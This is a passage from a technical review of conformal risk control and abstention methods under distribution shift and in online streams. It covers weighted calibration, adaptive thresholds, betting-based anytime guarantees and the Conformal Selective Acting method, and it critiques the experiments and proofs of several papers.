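| Plug-in estimates | 1,024 | 662 |

Weighted conformal prediction was not designed to guarantee both limits, so its failures show only that it cannot replace a method that guarantees both.

Because of the safety margins, the estimated-weight version needs a lot of data. In one setting, it needed 1,048,576 cases to issue a certificate in every run, compared with 16,384 for the version with known weights. The two versions also differ in other ways, so estimating the weights may account for only part of this 64-fold increase. With about a million cases, the estimated-weight version issued a certificate in every run with four groups, in 72% of runs with eight, and in none with 16 or more. But using fewer groups makes it less plausible that all cases in a group have the same weight.

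Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Liu and colleagues prove that if the user knows only an upper bound on the weights, some situations comfortably meet both limits, yet no valid method can reliably certify them, however much data it has. Within any group of similar inputs, the new cases could be concentrated among the riskier ones, and a finite sample cannot rule this out.

Their simulations also suggest that effective sample size is a better measure of the data needed when it is calculated from the accepted cases alone. The number of labelled cases required had a rank correlation of 0.94 with this measure, compared with 0.03 for the usual one. In the question-answering example, the system accepts 720 easy and 80 hard calibration questions, which together have an effective sample size of about 541. The evidence comes mainly from one family of simulations; in a second family, the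 correlation was only 0.50.

Liu and colleagues then calibrated on questions about Wikipedia articles and tested on questions about news stories. The system had to answer at least 60% of the questions with an error rate of at most 10%. The method certified no threshold for Llama-3-8B or DeepSeek-V4-Flash in any of the 1,000 runs. A later check of the test labels supported this result, because at a 10% error rate Llama could have answered only about 5% of the questions and DeepSeek about 21%. The plug-in method nevertheless certified a threshold for Llama in 99.9% of runs, and the true error rate in those runs was about 28%.

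### Label shift

In a label shift, label frequencies change, but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. For example, a disease may rise in frequency from 10% to 30% without any change in its symptoms. Each calibration patient with the disease then gets a weight of 3, and each patient without it gets 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The weighted rule above doesn't apply directly because the new patient's label is unknown. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that multiplying each calibration loss by its weight allows the ordinary rule to be used, with B replaced by the largest possible weighted loss.

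The user can estimate the new frequencies from the model's predictions. Suppose a test flags 80% of patients with a disease and 10% of those without it. It then flags 17% of all patients when 10% of them have the disease, and 31% when 30% do. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used the same idea to detect label shifts, by comparing the labels predicted in a window of 50 cases with their usual frequencies. This test caught 95% to 99% of the label shifts missed by detectors based on the model's confidence or its internal representation of the input.

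### When the form of the shift is unknown

A user who cannot say how the data have changed cannot calculate either kind of weight. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, developed a rule for this situation. Before seeing the data, the user gives each past case a fixed weight between 0 and 1, usually lower for older cases. The new case has a weight of 1. The rule then picks the smallest λ for which

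[w₁L₁(λ) + … + wₙLₙ(λ) + B] / [w₁ + … + wₙ + 1] ≤ α.

These weights do not turn the old mix into the new one. They only reduce the influence of cases that may be out of date, so the expected loss can still exceed α. For losses between 0 and B, the excess is at most

B × [w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ] / [w₁ + … + wₙ + 1].

Here dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the data would change if past case i and the new case swapped places. It is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. If the cases are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero, so the expected loss is at most α whatever the weights.

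In the question-answering example, with independent questions, each dᵢ is 0.3, because the share of hard questions rose from 20% to 50%. With equal weights, the bound therefore allows an excess of 30 percentage points, although the actual risk rose by only 2.7 points. The bound is so loose because it has to cover every possible loss, including one that is always 1 on hard questions and 0 on easy ones. (An earlier bound by Angelopoulos and colleagues adds up the distances without averaging them. For 1,000 cases it would allow an excess of 300, for a loss that cannot exceed 1.)

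Weights that favour recent cases help if some of the calibration data already come from the new mix. Suppose the mix changed 200 questions ago. With equal weights on all 1,000 questions, the possible excess is 24 points. If the latest question instead has a weight of 0.99, and each earlier question has 0.99 times the weight of the one after it, the possible excess falls to 4 points.

This scheme reduces the effective sample size. The weights of the past cases never add up to more than 99, however long the record is. The new case therefore always has at least 1% of the total weight, so with B = 1 the rule can never accept anything at a target below 1%.

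### Why the excess is usually unknown

Calculating the excess requires the distances dᵢ, which depend on the distributions of both inputs and labels. The user has not seen the new case's label and usually has only one record of past cases, in which each moment occurred once. With such a record, estimating how the whole distribution changed is generally harder than estimating the error rate.

Users can assume a limit on the speed of change instead. Suppose the cases are independent and their distribution moves by at most ε, in total variation distance, from one case to the next. With the 0.99 weights and B = 1, the excess is at most about 198ε. Few users will know ε to within a factor of ten, and this bound is about 2 percentage points if ε is 0.0001 but about 20 if ε is 0.001.

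The evidence that fixed weights are useful is therefore mostly experimental. Farinhas and colleagues simulated 2,000 time steps in which a model listed the labels that applied to each case. The loss was the share of true labels the model missed, with a target of 0.2.

| Simulated data | Mean loss, original rule | Mean loss, weighted rule |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.191 | 0.181 |
| Two sudden changes | 0.246 | 0.196 |
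| Gradual drift | 0.225 | 0.182 |

Averaged over ten runs and over time, the weighted rule met the target in all three simulations, while the original rule missed it whenever the data changed. The weighted rule got back to the target sooner after a sudden change, but did not necessarily meet it immediately.

The second test used 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states. The loss measured how far the true value fell outside a prediction interval, and the target was 0.05. Midway through the data, where transfers were more erratic, the original rule made its intervals too narrow and its loss exceeded the target, while the weighted rule's loss stayed close to the target. When Farinhas and colleagues shuffled the records, which made them exchangeable, the two rules performed about equally well.

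Another experiment weighted each past question by its similarity to the new one. On questions answered from Wikipedia, the weighted and unweighted rules both had a mean loss of 0.30, equal to the target, but the weighted rule needed an average of 23.0 candidate answers per question, compared with 24.6 for the unweighted rule. Because this experiment used random splits, it is evidence that the weights reduce the number of candidate answers needed on exchangeable data, but it provides little evidence about how they perform under distribution shift.

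All of these weights have to be set in advance, but a system that keeps receiving labels can also adjust its threshold as they arrive.

### Training the score on other shifts

SHIFT-JEV, published in October 2026, is meant to handle unknown shifts by improving the score. It is designed for language models that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to identify what a customer wants. The score combines several measures of the model's uncertainty, including, for the smallest model, whether the answer changes when the options are reordered. Saeed and colleagues trained the score to predict errors on ordinary data and on two practice shifts, separate from the test shifts. They then set thresholds by fixed-sequence testing with the exact binomial bound, a 10% target and δ = 10%.

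The test shifts included new subjects, changed label frequencies, requests that none of the options covered, and altered lists of options. The error rate among accepted cases exceeded the 10% target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests. When Saeed and colleagues instead used the model's highest option probability as the score, certified the same way, the error rate exceeded the target in 5 to 15 tests. With a rule that accepted a case whenever its conformal prediction set contained a single option, it exceeded the target in 9 to 14 tests.

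The comparison supports training the score on practice shifts, but the 10% failure probability does not apply to these results because the guarantee covers only kinds of data for which the system has its own calibration cases. SHIFT-JEV also measures how far each input is from familiar data and uses a more cautious threshold for unfamiliar inputs, but this made little difference. Saeed and colleagues had already left that distance out of the score because unfamiliar inputs are sometimes easy, and a model can be confidently wrong about familiar-looking questions.

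## How can the rule be adjusted as a time series unfolds?

Some systems receive the true label soon after each decision. An electricity forecaster gets the actual demand a day later, and a chatbot may get a thumbs up or down within seconds. Such a system can correct its threshold after each label arrives, even if no one knows how or why the data are changing.

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced the best-known way of adjusting the rule over time, adaptive conformal inference, in 2021. It makes a prediction set for each new case and changes the nominal error level as it goes. The sets become larger after one misses the true label and slightly smaller after one contains it. The method uses only whether each set contains the label. *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (Feldman, Ringel and colleagues, 2023) introduced Rolling Risk Control, which extends the method to any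 bounded loss by adjusting the rule's setting directly.

For an accept-or-abstain rule with threshold τ, the update after each case is

new τ = old τ + γ(α − ℓ),

where γ is a fixed step size and ℓ is the loss on the case, with an abstention counted as zero. With a 5% target and a step size of 0.01, an accepted error lowers the threshold by 0.0095, and any other case raises it by 0.0005. It takes 19 cases without an error to undo one error, so the threshold stays level when one case in 20 is an accepted error.

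### Why the average settles at the target

Adding up the updates over T cases gives

last τ − first τ = γ(αT − total loss),

and dividing by γT gives

average loss = α + (first τ − last τ) / (γT).

Suppose the scores and the first threshold lie between 0 and 1. The threshold can't fall far below 0, because once it is below 0 the rule abstains on every case, and each abstention raises the threshold. The average loss can therefore exceed α by at most about 1/(γT). This bound doesn't depend on how the data are generated, so it holds even if an adversary chooses the cases.

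The bound tightens slowly. With a step size of 0.01, the average loss could exceed the target by up to about 0.1 after 1,000 cases and 0.01 after 10,000, so with a 5% target it could be about 15% over the first 1,000 cases. A step size of 0.1 would make the bound ten times tighter, but a single error would move the threshold by almost a tenth of its range.

Feldman and colleagues also prove that the average loss cannot stay far below the target if the least cautious setting always has a loss above the target. Abstention rules don't meet this condition, since accepting a right answer has a loss of zero. During a long streak of right answers, the threshold could climb far above 1 and then take a long time to come back down. Capping the threshold at 1 prevents this, and the upper bound on the average loss still holds because the cap can only make the rule stricter.

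A lower limit of 0 on the threshold is riskier. Suppose the threshold is at 0, rises to 0.0005 after an abstention, and the rule then accepts a wrong answer with a score below 0.0005. Without the limit, the threshold would fall to −0.009, and the rule would have to abstain on about 18 more cases before it could accept another. With the limit, the threshold falls only to 0, so an adversary can make every second case an accepted error.

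A correct long-run average can also hide regular failures. Feldman and colleagues tested their method on a camera system that estimates the distance to every point in a road scene. They aimed for 20% of pixels to fall outside their prediction intervals, and the average was 20.00%. But in more than 19% of frames, over 40% of the pixels in the centre of the image fell outside. They therefore extended the method to control several losses together, such as one for the whole image and one for its centre.

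They also sped up the response to sudden changes while keeping the long-run guarantee. The proof requires a fixed step size, but the system can pass the setting through a function, such as an exponential, that turns equal steps into larger changes when the setting is far from its usual value.

### Marginal or selective risk

Because the update above counts abstentions as zero loss, it controls only the marginal accepted risk. If the threshold stays below its cap, this risk eventually approaches α, so the selective risk ends up above α whenever the rule abstains.

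To target selective risk, we can base the update on A × (L − α) instead, where A is again 1 for an accepted case and 0 for an abstention, and L is the loss of the model's output:

new τ = old τ − γ × A × (L − α).

Adding up the updates and dividing by γ times the number of accepted cases, N, gives

selective risk = α + (first τ − last τ) / (γN).

This looks like the earlier result with N in place of T, but abstentions no longer raise the threshold. Once the threshold is below every score, the rule abstains on everything, N stops growing and the threshold never moves again.

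Suppose the score is a random number between 0 and 1, the model is wrong 20% of the time, and the threshold starts at 0.5. With a 5% target and a step size of 0.01, each accepted case lowers the threshold by an average of 0.0015. The rule therefore stops accepting cases after about 333 acceptances, about 67 of them wrong. The selective risk stays at 20%, which is 15 percentage points above the target and matches the formula's 0.5/(0.01 × 333). From then on the system abstains on every case, even if the model later improves.

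If labels also arrive for the rejected cases, the user can see how a looser threshold would have performed and restart the system. But in many applications, nobody finds out whether a withheld answer was right.

### Learning from accepted answers only

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents a method called ExAUL for this situation. It assumes that users rate the answers they receive and that the system learns nothing about the answers it withholds. The questions may come from an adversary who has seen all the system's past decisions.

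ExAUL keeps a list of 1,000 possible thresholds, each with a weight, and draws one at random for each question in proportion to the weights. Thresholds that lead to high losses lose weight. For 30,000 questions and a 5% target, the loss is 0 for a right answer, about 0.055 for an abstention and about 0.994 for a wrong answer. These values are close to Chow's scheme with a loss of α for abstaining. Since each abstention has a small loss, the abstaining thresholds gradually lose weight, and a system that has stopped answering eventually tries again.

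The guarantee is based on regret, which is the system's total loss minus the total loss of the best single threshold in hindsight. One threshold on the list always abstains, so a system with low regret cannot do much worse than one that never answers. Compared with abstaining, a right answer saves a loss of about α and a wrong one adds about 1 − α. Low regret therefore limits how far errors can exceed a share α of the accepted answers. With λ as the weight that the loss gives to errors relative to abstentions, the exact result is

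sum of A × (L − α) ≤ N/λ + (1 + 1/λ) × regret.

Lee and colleagues set λ to √T. Their regret bound also grows in proportion to √T, so the excess per question shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

An ordinary algorithm for this kind of feedback would update only the threshold it had drawn, which is slow with 1,000 thresholds. ExAUL uses one rating to update every threshold that would have accepted the answer, since they would all have had the same result. After an abstention, it updates every threshold that would have abstained. This removes a factor of about √1,000, or 32, from the regret bound, which then grows at the same rate as if every label were available.

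The bound is still loose. With 60,000 questions and δ = 5%, it allows a selective risk about 5 percentage points above the target if the system accepts every question, and about 10 points above if it accepts half.

Lee and colleagues tested ExAUL on streams of 60,000 questions that combined TriviaQA with the harder Natural Questions. The table shows the percentage of accepted answers that were wrong, against a target of 10%, when the two sets were mixed throughout and when all the TriviaQA questions came first.

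| Share from Natural Questions | GPT-5.4, mixed | Llama-3.1-8B, mixed | GPT-5.4, one after the other | Llama-3.1-8B, one after the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.0% | 8.2% | 7.2% | 8.4% |
| 40% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 8.3% | 9.4% |
| 60% | 10.5% | 10.8% | 9.3% | 10.7% |
| 80% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 11.1% | 12.4% |

When most questions were hard, the system missed its target in seven of eight tests, though by less than the theorem allows. The overall rate also combines two very different rates. Whatever the mix of questions, about 16% to 21% of the accepted answers were wrong for Natural Questions and 5% to 7% for TriviaQA.

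In another test, a language model acting as an adversary first asked only hard questions, which made ExAUL abstain so often that few errors got through. The adversary then mixed questions on which GPT-5.4 was overconfident with easy ones on which GPT-5.4 was underconfident. The selective risk still stayed below the 20% target over 15,000 questions. In a simulated conversation of the same length with a 10% target, the selective risk fell to about 11%, compared with 19% without abstention.

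All these figures depend on simulated users. In the question-answering tests, a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, compared each answer with the reference answer and agreed with human judges about 92% of the time. Disagreement of about 8% is large relative to a 10% target, so the method could miss that target substantially without the figures showing it.

Kotte presents a proof that a system with feedback only on accepted answers cannot guarantee an error-rate limit at every moment. An adversary only has to make the first accepted answer wrong, which puts the error rate at 100%. Contrary to Kotte's conclusion, labels for rejected cases would not solve the problem, because the system must still accept an answer before it sees that answer's label. The extra labels can, however, help the system judge when to start answering again.

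### Kotte's transfer tests

Kotte also tested adaptive thresholds under sudden shifts, calibrating each system on one dataset and using it on another, in 16 combinations of datasets and models. The shifts were from names in news to names in social media or Wikipedia, and from trivia questions to search queries. The target selective risk was 10%, and the base risks on the new data ranged from 40% to 84%.

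Fixed thresholds missed the target in 14 of the 16 tests. Adaptive thresholds also missed it in 14, at each of seven step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. The exceptions were systems that abstained on all or nearly all cases. Kotte attributes the failures to a base risk too far above the target for adaptation to help.

There is a simpler possible explanation. Kotte's score is higher for safer cases, and the system answers when the score is at or above a threshold λ. The printed update is

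new λ = old λ + γ(α − ℓ).

After an error, this update lowers λ, which is the wrong direction because it lets the system answer more often. The same sign appears in the algorithm, in a theorem about "the implemented update", and in the text's description. With this sign, errors loosen the rule and lead to more errors, while abstentions tighten it and lead to more abstentions. The threshold should therefore move to one end of its range or the other.

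The results fit this pattern. Eight of the 16 adaptive systems abstained on at most 10% of cases and were wrong on at least 43% of the answers they gave. Another four abstained on more than 90% of cases. In one test, the system answered 99% of cases and got 53% of those wrong, so its marginal accepted risk was about 52%. With the correct sign and a step size of 0.01, this risk could have been at most about 20 points above the 10% target after 500 cases, and less in a longer test. Larger steps also made the marginal risk miss its target more often, in 12 tests at the largest step size and 9 at the smallest, whereas a correct update should normally reach its target sooner with larger steps.

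Kotte's theorem shows that the average loss ends up near α as long as the threshold never reaches the end of its range. The theorem does not reveal an update with the wrong sign, because summing the updates leads to the same result with either sign. But a threshold that moves in the wrong direction tends to reach the end of its range, and then the theorem no longer applies.

If the code uses the printed sign, the adaptive tests are not evidence about adaptive conformal inference, though the failures of the fixed thresholds are unaffected. Kotte reports that under gradual change, adaptation reduced the number of missed targets from 15 to 1 in 25 tests. But with the wrong sign, a system can avoid missing its target by drifting until it always abstains, so the count alone does not show that adaptation worked.

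Correcting the sign alone would not have met Kotte's target, because the update controls the marginal accepted risk. To lower that risk to 10%, the system would have to abstain on at least 30% of cases at the lowest base risk and 74% at the highest. Its selective risk would then be at least 14% and 38%, respectively.

### Prediction sets for selected cases

A selection rule that changes over time can break exchangeability even if the data distribution stays the same. Suppose a laboratory receives drug candidates one at a time and predicts how strongly each will bind to its target. It reports a prediction interval only for promising candidates, and it relaxes its standard slightly each time it selects one. If it calibrates the intervals on the past candidates that meet the current standard, those candidates are not exchangeable with the new candidate, because they helped to set the standard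 and the new candidate did not.

*CAP* ("calibration after adaptive pick"; Bao, Huo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by choosing the calibration cases more carefully. In one simulated stream with a target miss rate of 10%, ordinary conformal intervals missed the true value in 21% of the selected cases, and CAP's intervals missed it in 7.6%.

An earlier version of CAP kept a past case for calibration only if the case met the current standard and the rule in force when it arrived would have made the same decision about the new case. Sale and Ramdas (2025), in *Online Selective Conformal Prediction*, found that the calibration set can still depend on the order of the cases. If the new case and a past case traded places, CAP would check the other past cases against a different case, and some of them might no longer qualify. In a simulation with 30 cases, the intervals missed more often than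 the target rate of 40%.

Sale and Ramdas's solution, EXPRESS, keeps a past case for calibration only if every earlier rule would have treated it and the new case alike. This restores exchangeability, but few cases may qualify. In the same simulation, about 18% of the intervals were infinitely long because too few calibration cases remained. In a longer simulation, this share kept growing. One variant checks only the most recent decisions. Another combines EXPRESS with intervals calibrated on cases labelled before the stream began.

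The version of CAP published in November 2025 has a stricter rule than the earlier one. It compares decisions only at the times when a case meeting the current standard arrived, so it keeps every calibration case that EXPRESS would keep and sometimes more. Bao and colleagues prove that, for independent cases from one distribution, the intervals for selected cases miss with probability at most α. This version can also return infinite intervals. When the selection standard only becomes stricter, Bao and colleagues recommend calibrating on all past cases that meet the current standard, which is valid in that situation.

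None of these guarantees covers distribution shift, so for shifting data both papers use adaptive conformal inference, updated only on selected cases. According to Sale and Ramdas, with a step size of 0.01 and a starting level of 10%, the share of misses is within about 9 percentage points of the target after 1,000 selected cases. Unlike the update for selective risk, this one does not shut down, because it changes the length of the intervals while a separate rule selects the cases.

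### Decisions that cannot be taken back

Conformal selection, the batch method that limits the expected share of errors among accepted cases, is also difficult to use on a stream. Rerunning it whenever a new case arrives may reverse earlier acceptances. With a 10% target, for example, it accepts a first case with a p-value of 0.1, but if the second case has a p-value of 0.2, it then accepts neither. A company that has already invited the first applicant to an interview cannot easily withdraw the invitation.

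Liu, Xi and colleagues, in *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes*, solve this by giving each position in the stream a fixed share of the error budget. The shares add up to at most 1. The method looks for the largest k for which at least k cases have a p-value of at most

k × target × the case's share,

and accepts all the cases that meet this limit. As more cases arrive, k can only rise, so the method never withdraws an acceptance, though it may accept an earlier case that it had passed over. In simulations with 500 arrivals, ordinary conformal selection reversed between 5 and 14 acceptances on average, depending on the prediction model, and the new method reversed none.

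At any time, the expected share of errors among the cases accepted so far is at most the target. This guarantee requires the calibration and new cases to be exchangeable, and the method receives no feedback on whether its acceptances were correct, so it cannot adapt to a shift. The p-value limits are also strict at first. If a 10% target is split equally among 1,000 cases, a case accepted on its own needs a p-value of at most 0.0001. Once 100 cases qualify together, the limit rises to 0.01.

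### Abstaining from part of a forecast

A forecast often covers many future steps, such as each of the next 24 hours, and the model may be reliable for only some of them. Stradiotti, Devos and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horion Time series Forecasting*, study three ways to abstain. The system can accept or reject the whole forecast, accept it up to some step and drop the rest, or accept any unbroken stretch of steps. The last option suits traffic forecasts after a crash, when the next few minutes may be harder to predict than the next hour.

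The method estimates the squared error at each step and gives a fixed reward for every step it accepts. It chooses the steps with the lowest total of estimated error minus reward. Suppose the estimated errors for four steps are 1, 2, 4 and 1, and the reward is 3. Stopping after one, two, three or four steps gives totals of −2, −3, −2 and −4, so the method accepts all four. The third step's estimated error is larger than the reward, but the forecast has to include that step to reach the fourth.

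Rules of this kind provably have the lowest selective risk for a given acceptance rate if the expected errors are known. In practice, a neural network estimates the errors, and the user sets the reward to reach the desired acceptance rate on a calibration set. The method outperformed existing methods on 24 datasets, but it does not guarantee that the risk stays below a target. It also assumes that whole series, such as the records of different patients, are exchangeable, although the steps within each series may depend on one another.

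Conformal risk control could add a guarantee for forecasts that start at the first step. Lowering the reward can only shorten such a forecast, so it cannot increase the total loss on accepted steps. If the user caps the loss and treats each series as one case, the standard calibration limits the average accepted loss per series. This does not work when the forecast may start anywhere, because changing the reward can move the accepted stretch to different steps. With estimated errors of 1, 10, 2, 2 and 2, a reward of 1.5 selects only the first step, while a reward of 3 selects only the last three.

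### Financial risk forecasts

Banks cannot treat their daily losses as exchangeable, because volatile days cluster together. They forecast a value at risk, which losses should rarely exceed, and an expected shortfall, the average loss on days when they do. *Finite-Sample Conformal Risk Bounds for Joint Value-at-Risk and Expected-Shortfall Forecasting* (Ye, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal risk control to choose a single amount by which to raise both forecasts. Its loss function increases with the size of each breach relative to the model's predicted gap between the two forecasts.

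For exchangeable data, the usual guarantee applies to this loss. For dependent data, Ye and colleagues start from the bound for fixed weights on past cases and add terms for changes in market conditions and for the dependence between distant days. They state that users cannot reliably estimate these terms from a single price history. Their online version has a long-run guarantee under any shift, provided that the target remains achievable within the allowed range and the adjustment is not at its limits too much of the time.

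In tests on eight exchange rates, Bitcoin and other financial series, losses exceeded the value at risk 2.51% of the time, against a target of 2.5%. The method did about 2% better than the strongest conformal alternatives on a standard score for the two forecasts together, but the difference was not statistically significant. The guarantees cover the average of the chosen loss, so they do not ensure that the expected-shortfall forecast is accurate. The system never abstains, and instead raises its estimate of possible losses when the forecasts become less reliable.

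## Can a guarantee hold at every moment of a stream?

A hospital whose contract caps the error rate on released answers may need a limit that holds whenever someone checks, not only in the long run. It can't guarantee this by recomputing an ordinary confidence bound after every case and certifying the threshold as soon as the bound meets the target.

Suppose the target is 10%, δ is 5%, and the threshold's true error rate is just above 10%, so nobody should certify it. The exact binomial bound certifies the threshold after 29 accepted cases with no errors, after 46 with at most one, or after 61 with at most two. The chance of a false certificate is below 5% at each of these points alone, but the chance of getting one by the 61st case is about 9%.

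The chance of a false certificate keeps rising after that. The margin in an ordinary bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the observed error rate keeps straying from the true rate by amounts proportional to √(log log n / n), which eventually exceed that margin. The eventual chance of a false certificate approaches 100% as the true rate approaches the target.

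### Betting on a threshold

A betting test, like the one in Kotte's comparison of bounds, allows for constant checking. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the threshold is safe. After each accepted case, the test multiplies the wealth by

1 − b(loss − α),

where b is the size of the bet. The gambler must choose b before seeing the case, and it can be at most 1/(1 − α), so that wealth never falls below zero.

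If the threshold is unsafe, the expected loss on each accepted case is above α, whatever happened before. The multiplier then has an expected value of at most 1, so the game is never in the gambler's favour. Ville's inequality limits to δ the chance that wealth ever reaches 1/δ in such a game. To see why, imagine many gamblers who each start with $1 and stop if they reach $20. Their average final wealth cannot exceed $1, so at most one in 20 of them can ever reach $20. (At any fixed time, the wealth is an e-value, like those that SCoRE uses for batches.)

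With α = 10%, b = 0.5 and δ = 5%, a correct answer multiplies wealth by 1.05 and an error multiplies it by 0.55. Wealth reaches 20, which certifies the threshold, after 62 correct answers in a row. One error along the way raises the total to 75 cases.

A single binomial test with a sample size fixed in advance needs only 29 correct answers. The largest allowed bet would also certify after 29 correct answers, but one error would permanently reduce the wealth to zero. The best bet for a true error rate p is (α − p)/(α(1 − α)). With that bet, certification takes roughly 60 accepted cases if the true rate is 2%, 180 if it is 5%, and 1,260 if it is 8%. Because p is unknown, practical tests base each bet on the losses so far.

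The cases do not have to be exchangeable. But reaching 1/δ is only evidence against the claim that the threshold has been unsafe all along, so if the data change, a threshold that was safe last month can be certified and still be unsafe today.

### A calibration set that keeps growing

*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) assumes that independent labelled cases keep arriving from one fixed distribution, and that the user recalibrates as the calibration set grows. Its rule picks the least cautious setting whose average calibration loss is at most α minus a safety margin. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk is then at most α at every sample size.

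The loss must be monotone, so the margin only has to work at the setting where the true risk reaches α. The table gives the margins, in percentage points, that their formulas imply for prediction sets with a 10% target and δ = 10%.

| Guarantee | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| On average over calibration sets | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| With 90% probability, at one sample size | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| With 90% probability, at every sample size | 3.4 | 1.2 |

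The anytime rule has to use its most cautious setting until it has 53 cases. Hultberg and colleagues also prove that, in typical conditions, if a margin fixed in advance shrinks at a faster rate, the true risk will exceed α at infinitely many sample sizes.

The theorem requires a monotone loss, so it covers the marginal accepted risk of an accept-or-abstain rule but not the selective risk. Khosravi and Huo (2026) measured both risks in *Conformal Selective Acting* for A-RCPS, an earlier betting method that also controls marginal risk at every moment. In a simulation with a 10% target, A-RCPS had a marginal risk of 4.2% but a selective risk of 14.7%.

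Hultberg and colleagues extend their method to a known distribution shift by weighting the calibration losses. The weights must be exact, and the margin depends on the sum of the squared weights, no matter how rare errors are. In the earlier question-answering example, hard questions rose from 20% to 50%. With a 3% target and δ = 10%, the weighted method would need about 10,000 calibration questions before it could accept anything, compared with 188 without a shift.

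### Conformal Selective Acting

Khosravi and Huo developed Conformal Selective Acting (CSA) to control selective risk at every moment. They designed it for specialist language models that hospitals, law firms or banks run themselves and keep training while they use them. An automatic check, such as a rule about drug doses, passes or fails each output, and a failure counts as an error.

CSA runs a separate betting test for each of 15 thresholds, using the cases that each threshold would accept. At δ = 10%, a Bonferroni correction for the 15 tests raises the wealth needed for a certificate from 10 to 150. The system then uses the most permissive certified threshold, or abstains if there is none.

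CSA's bets are small when the target is strict. CSA divides the observed safety margin by (1 − α)², whereas the best bet divides it by α(1 − α). At a 10% target, CSA's bet is therefore one-ninth of the best bet. A threshold with no errors would need about 410 accepted cases to reach a wealth of 150, compared with 103 under a constant bet of 0.5.

The theorem bounds the realised selective risk, which is the share of accepted answers so far that failed the check. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, this share stays at most α plus an allowance at every moment. Some allowance is unavoidable because the first accepted answer may be wrong. For δ = 10% and no drift, the constants in the proof give an allowance of about 6 percentage points after 1,000 accepted answers and 2 points after 10,000. For a hospital with a 5% limit, the upper bound on the share after 1,000 accepted answers is therefore about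 11%.

### What CSA assumes

The system must fix the model, score and threshold before it sees each verdict. The theorem also assumes that a looser threshold never has a lower error rate. Khosravi and Huo make this more likely by calibrating the score on held-out data, but calibration cannot ensure it, especially as the model keeps changing. The assumption matters less than it seems because each threshold has its own test and its own share of δ.

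The more important assumption is that a threshold stays safe once it becomes safe. The basic version of CSA never withdraws a certificate, even if the model later gets much worse. Another version discards all certificates at scheduled times and starts again, which takes 100 to 400 rounds each time. Its bound includes an allowance for drift between restarts, which the user must set.

In a live test on mathematics problems, Khosravi and Huo estimated that the safe threshold became stricter three times over eight rounds of training. The estimated declines in the pass rate added up to about 40 percentage points. With only 100 problems per round, much of that could be noise. But if the drift were real and the user allowed for all of it without a restart, a 40% target would become an 80% bound. Khosravi and Huo set this allowance to zero in all their live tests.

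### Results on benchmarks and during training

The main tests used eight datasets and six target error rates from 5% to 30%, with ten streams for each combination. Each stream consisted of 30 shuffled passes through the test questions. In all 480 streams, CSA's running error rate stayed at or below the target after the first 500 acceptances. This measure excludes those 500, when a run of errors would affect the running rate most.

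The next table shows how many answers CSA accepted at three of the targets.

| Questions | Error rate without abstention | Accepted, 5% target | Accepted, 10% target | Accepted, 20% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.0% | 71.7% | 94.4% | 99.5% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 10.0% | 0% | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| MedNLI (clinical notes) | 21.0% | 0% | 19.4% | 28.9% |
| PubMedQA (medical papers) | 23.9% | 0% | 0% | 63.5% |
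| TAT-QA (financial reports) | 25.7% | 0% | 0% | 49.9% |
| HEAD-QA (health exams) | 26.0% | 0% | 0% | 62.2% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 31.5% | 0% | 0% | 39.4% |
| CaseHOLD (legal rulings) | 34.0% | 0% | 0% | 23.2% |

Khosravi and Huo motivate the method with a hospital that allows 5% of released answers to fail. At that target, CSA accepted no answers on any of the four medical datasets, probably because the scores were weak. On MedQA, 11.4% of accepted answers were wrong at both the 15% and the 20% target, which suggests that even the answers with the safest scores had an error rate above 10%.

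CSA accepted more cases than *Learn then Test* at looser targets. At the targets chosen for the main comparison, *Learn then Test* abstained on every case in three of the eight datasets. But *Learn then Test* calibrated once on held-out cases, while CSA kept learning from a verdict on every case in a very long stream.

They also rearranged the MedQA and GSM8K questions into 16 test streams, most of them designed to be difficult, for example by putting easy questions before hard ones. CSA again had no violations, but it accepted nothing in nine of the 16, so the paper's claim that CSA never abstains on everything is wrong. Eight of the nine probably used MedQA with a 5% or 10% target, where CSA had also accepted nothing on shuffled data.

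For the live tests, they kept training five models on their own correct answers while the models worked through 10,300 questions in total.

| Questions | Target | Error rate without abstention | Accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 15% | 19.0% | 64.7% | 10.1% |
| MedQA | 25% | 28.7% | 52.0% | 19.8% |
| HEAD-QA | 30% | 28.5% | 90.9% | 27.2% |
| CaseHOLD | 35% | 38.3% | 59.7% | 28.5% |
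| MATH | 40% | 51.2% | 53.3% | 32.2% |

These targets are too loose for most regulated uses, and the HEAD-QA target is higher than the error rate without any abstention. The results also provide little evidence about drift, because Khosravi and Huo lengthened the streams by replaying each record five times in shuffled order, which mixes answers from earlier and later versions of the model.

On HEAD-QA with targets of 20% and 25%, CSA and every other method without violations abstained on all questions. The paper explains that no valid method can act when the base risk exceeds the target, but this is incorrect, since CSA did so on MedQA in the same table. At a 25% target, the minimum abstention rate for HEAD-QA is only 4.7%, and a fixed threshold accepted 82.3% of answers with an error rate of 24.0%. The difficulty was proving that the threshold's error rate was below 25%. Even with the best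 bet, reaching a wealth of 150 would take about 19,000 accepted cases, and the threshold accepted only about 16,500 in the whole stream.

The MATH result is harder to explain. In at least one run, CSA's running error rate reached 57.7% after the first 500 acceptances, which is worse than with no abstention. The paper reports no violations because here it counts only error rates above the theorem's full bound. But with the proof's constants and δ = 10%, that bound is about 48% after 500 acceptances, so 57.7% should have counted as a violation unless the paper also allowed for drift.

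### When the verdict arrives

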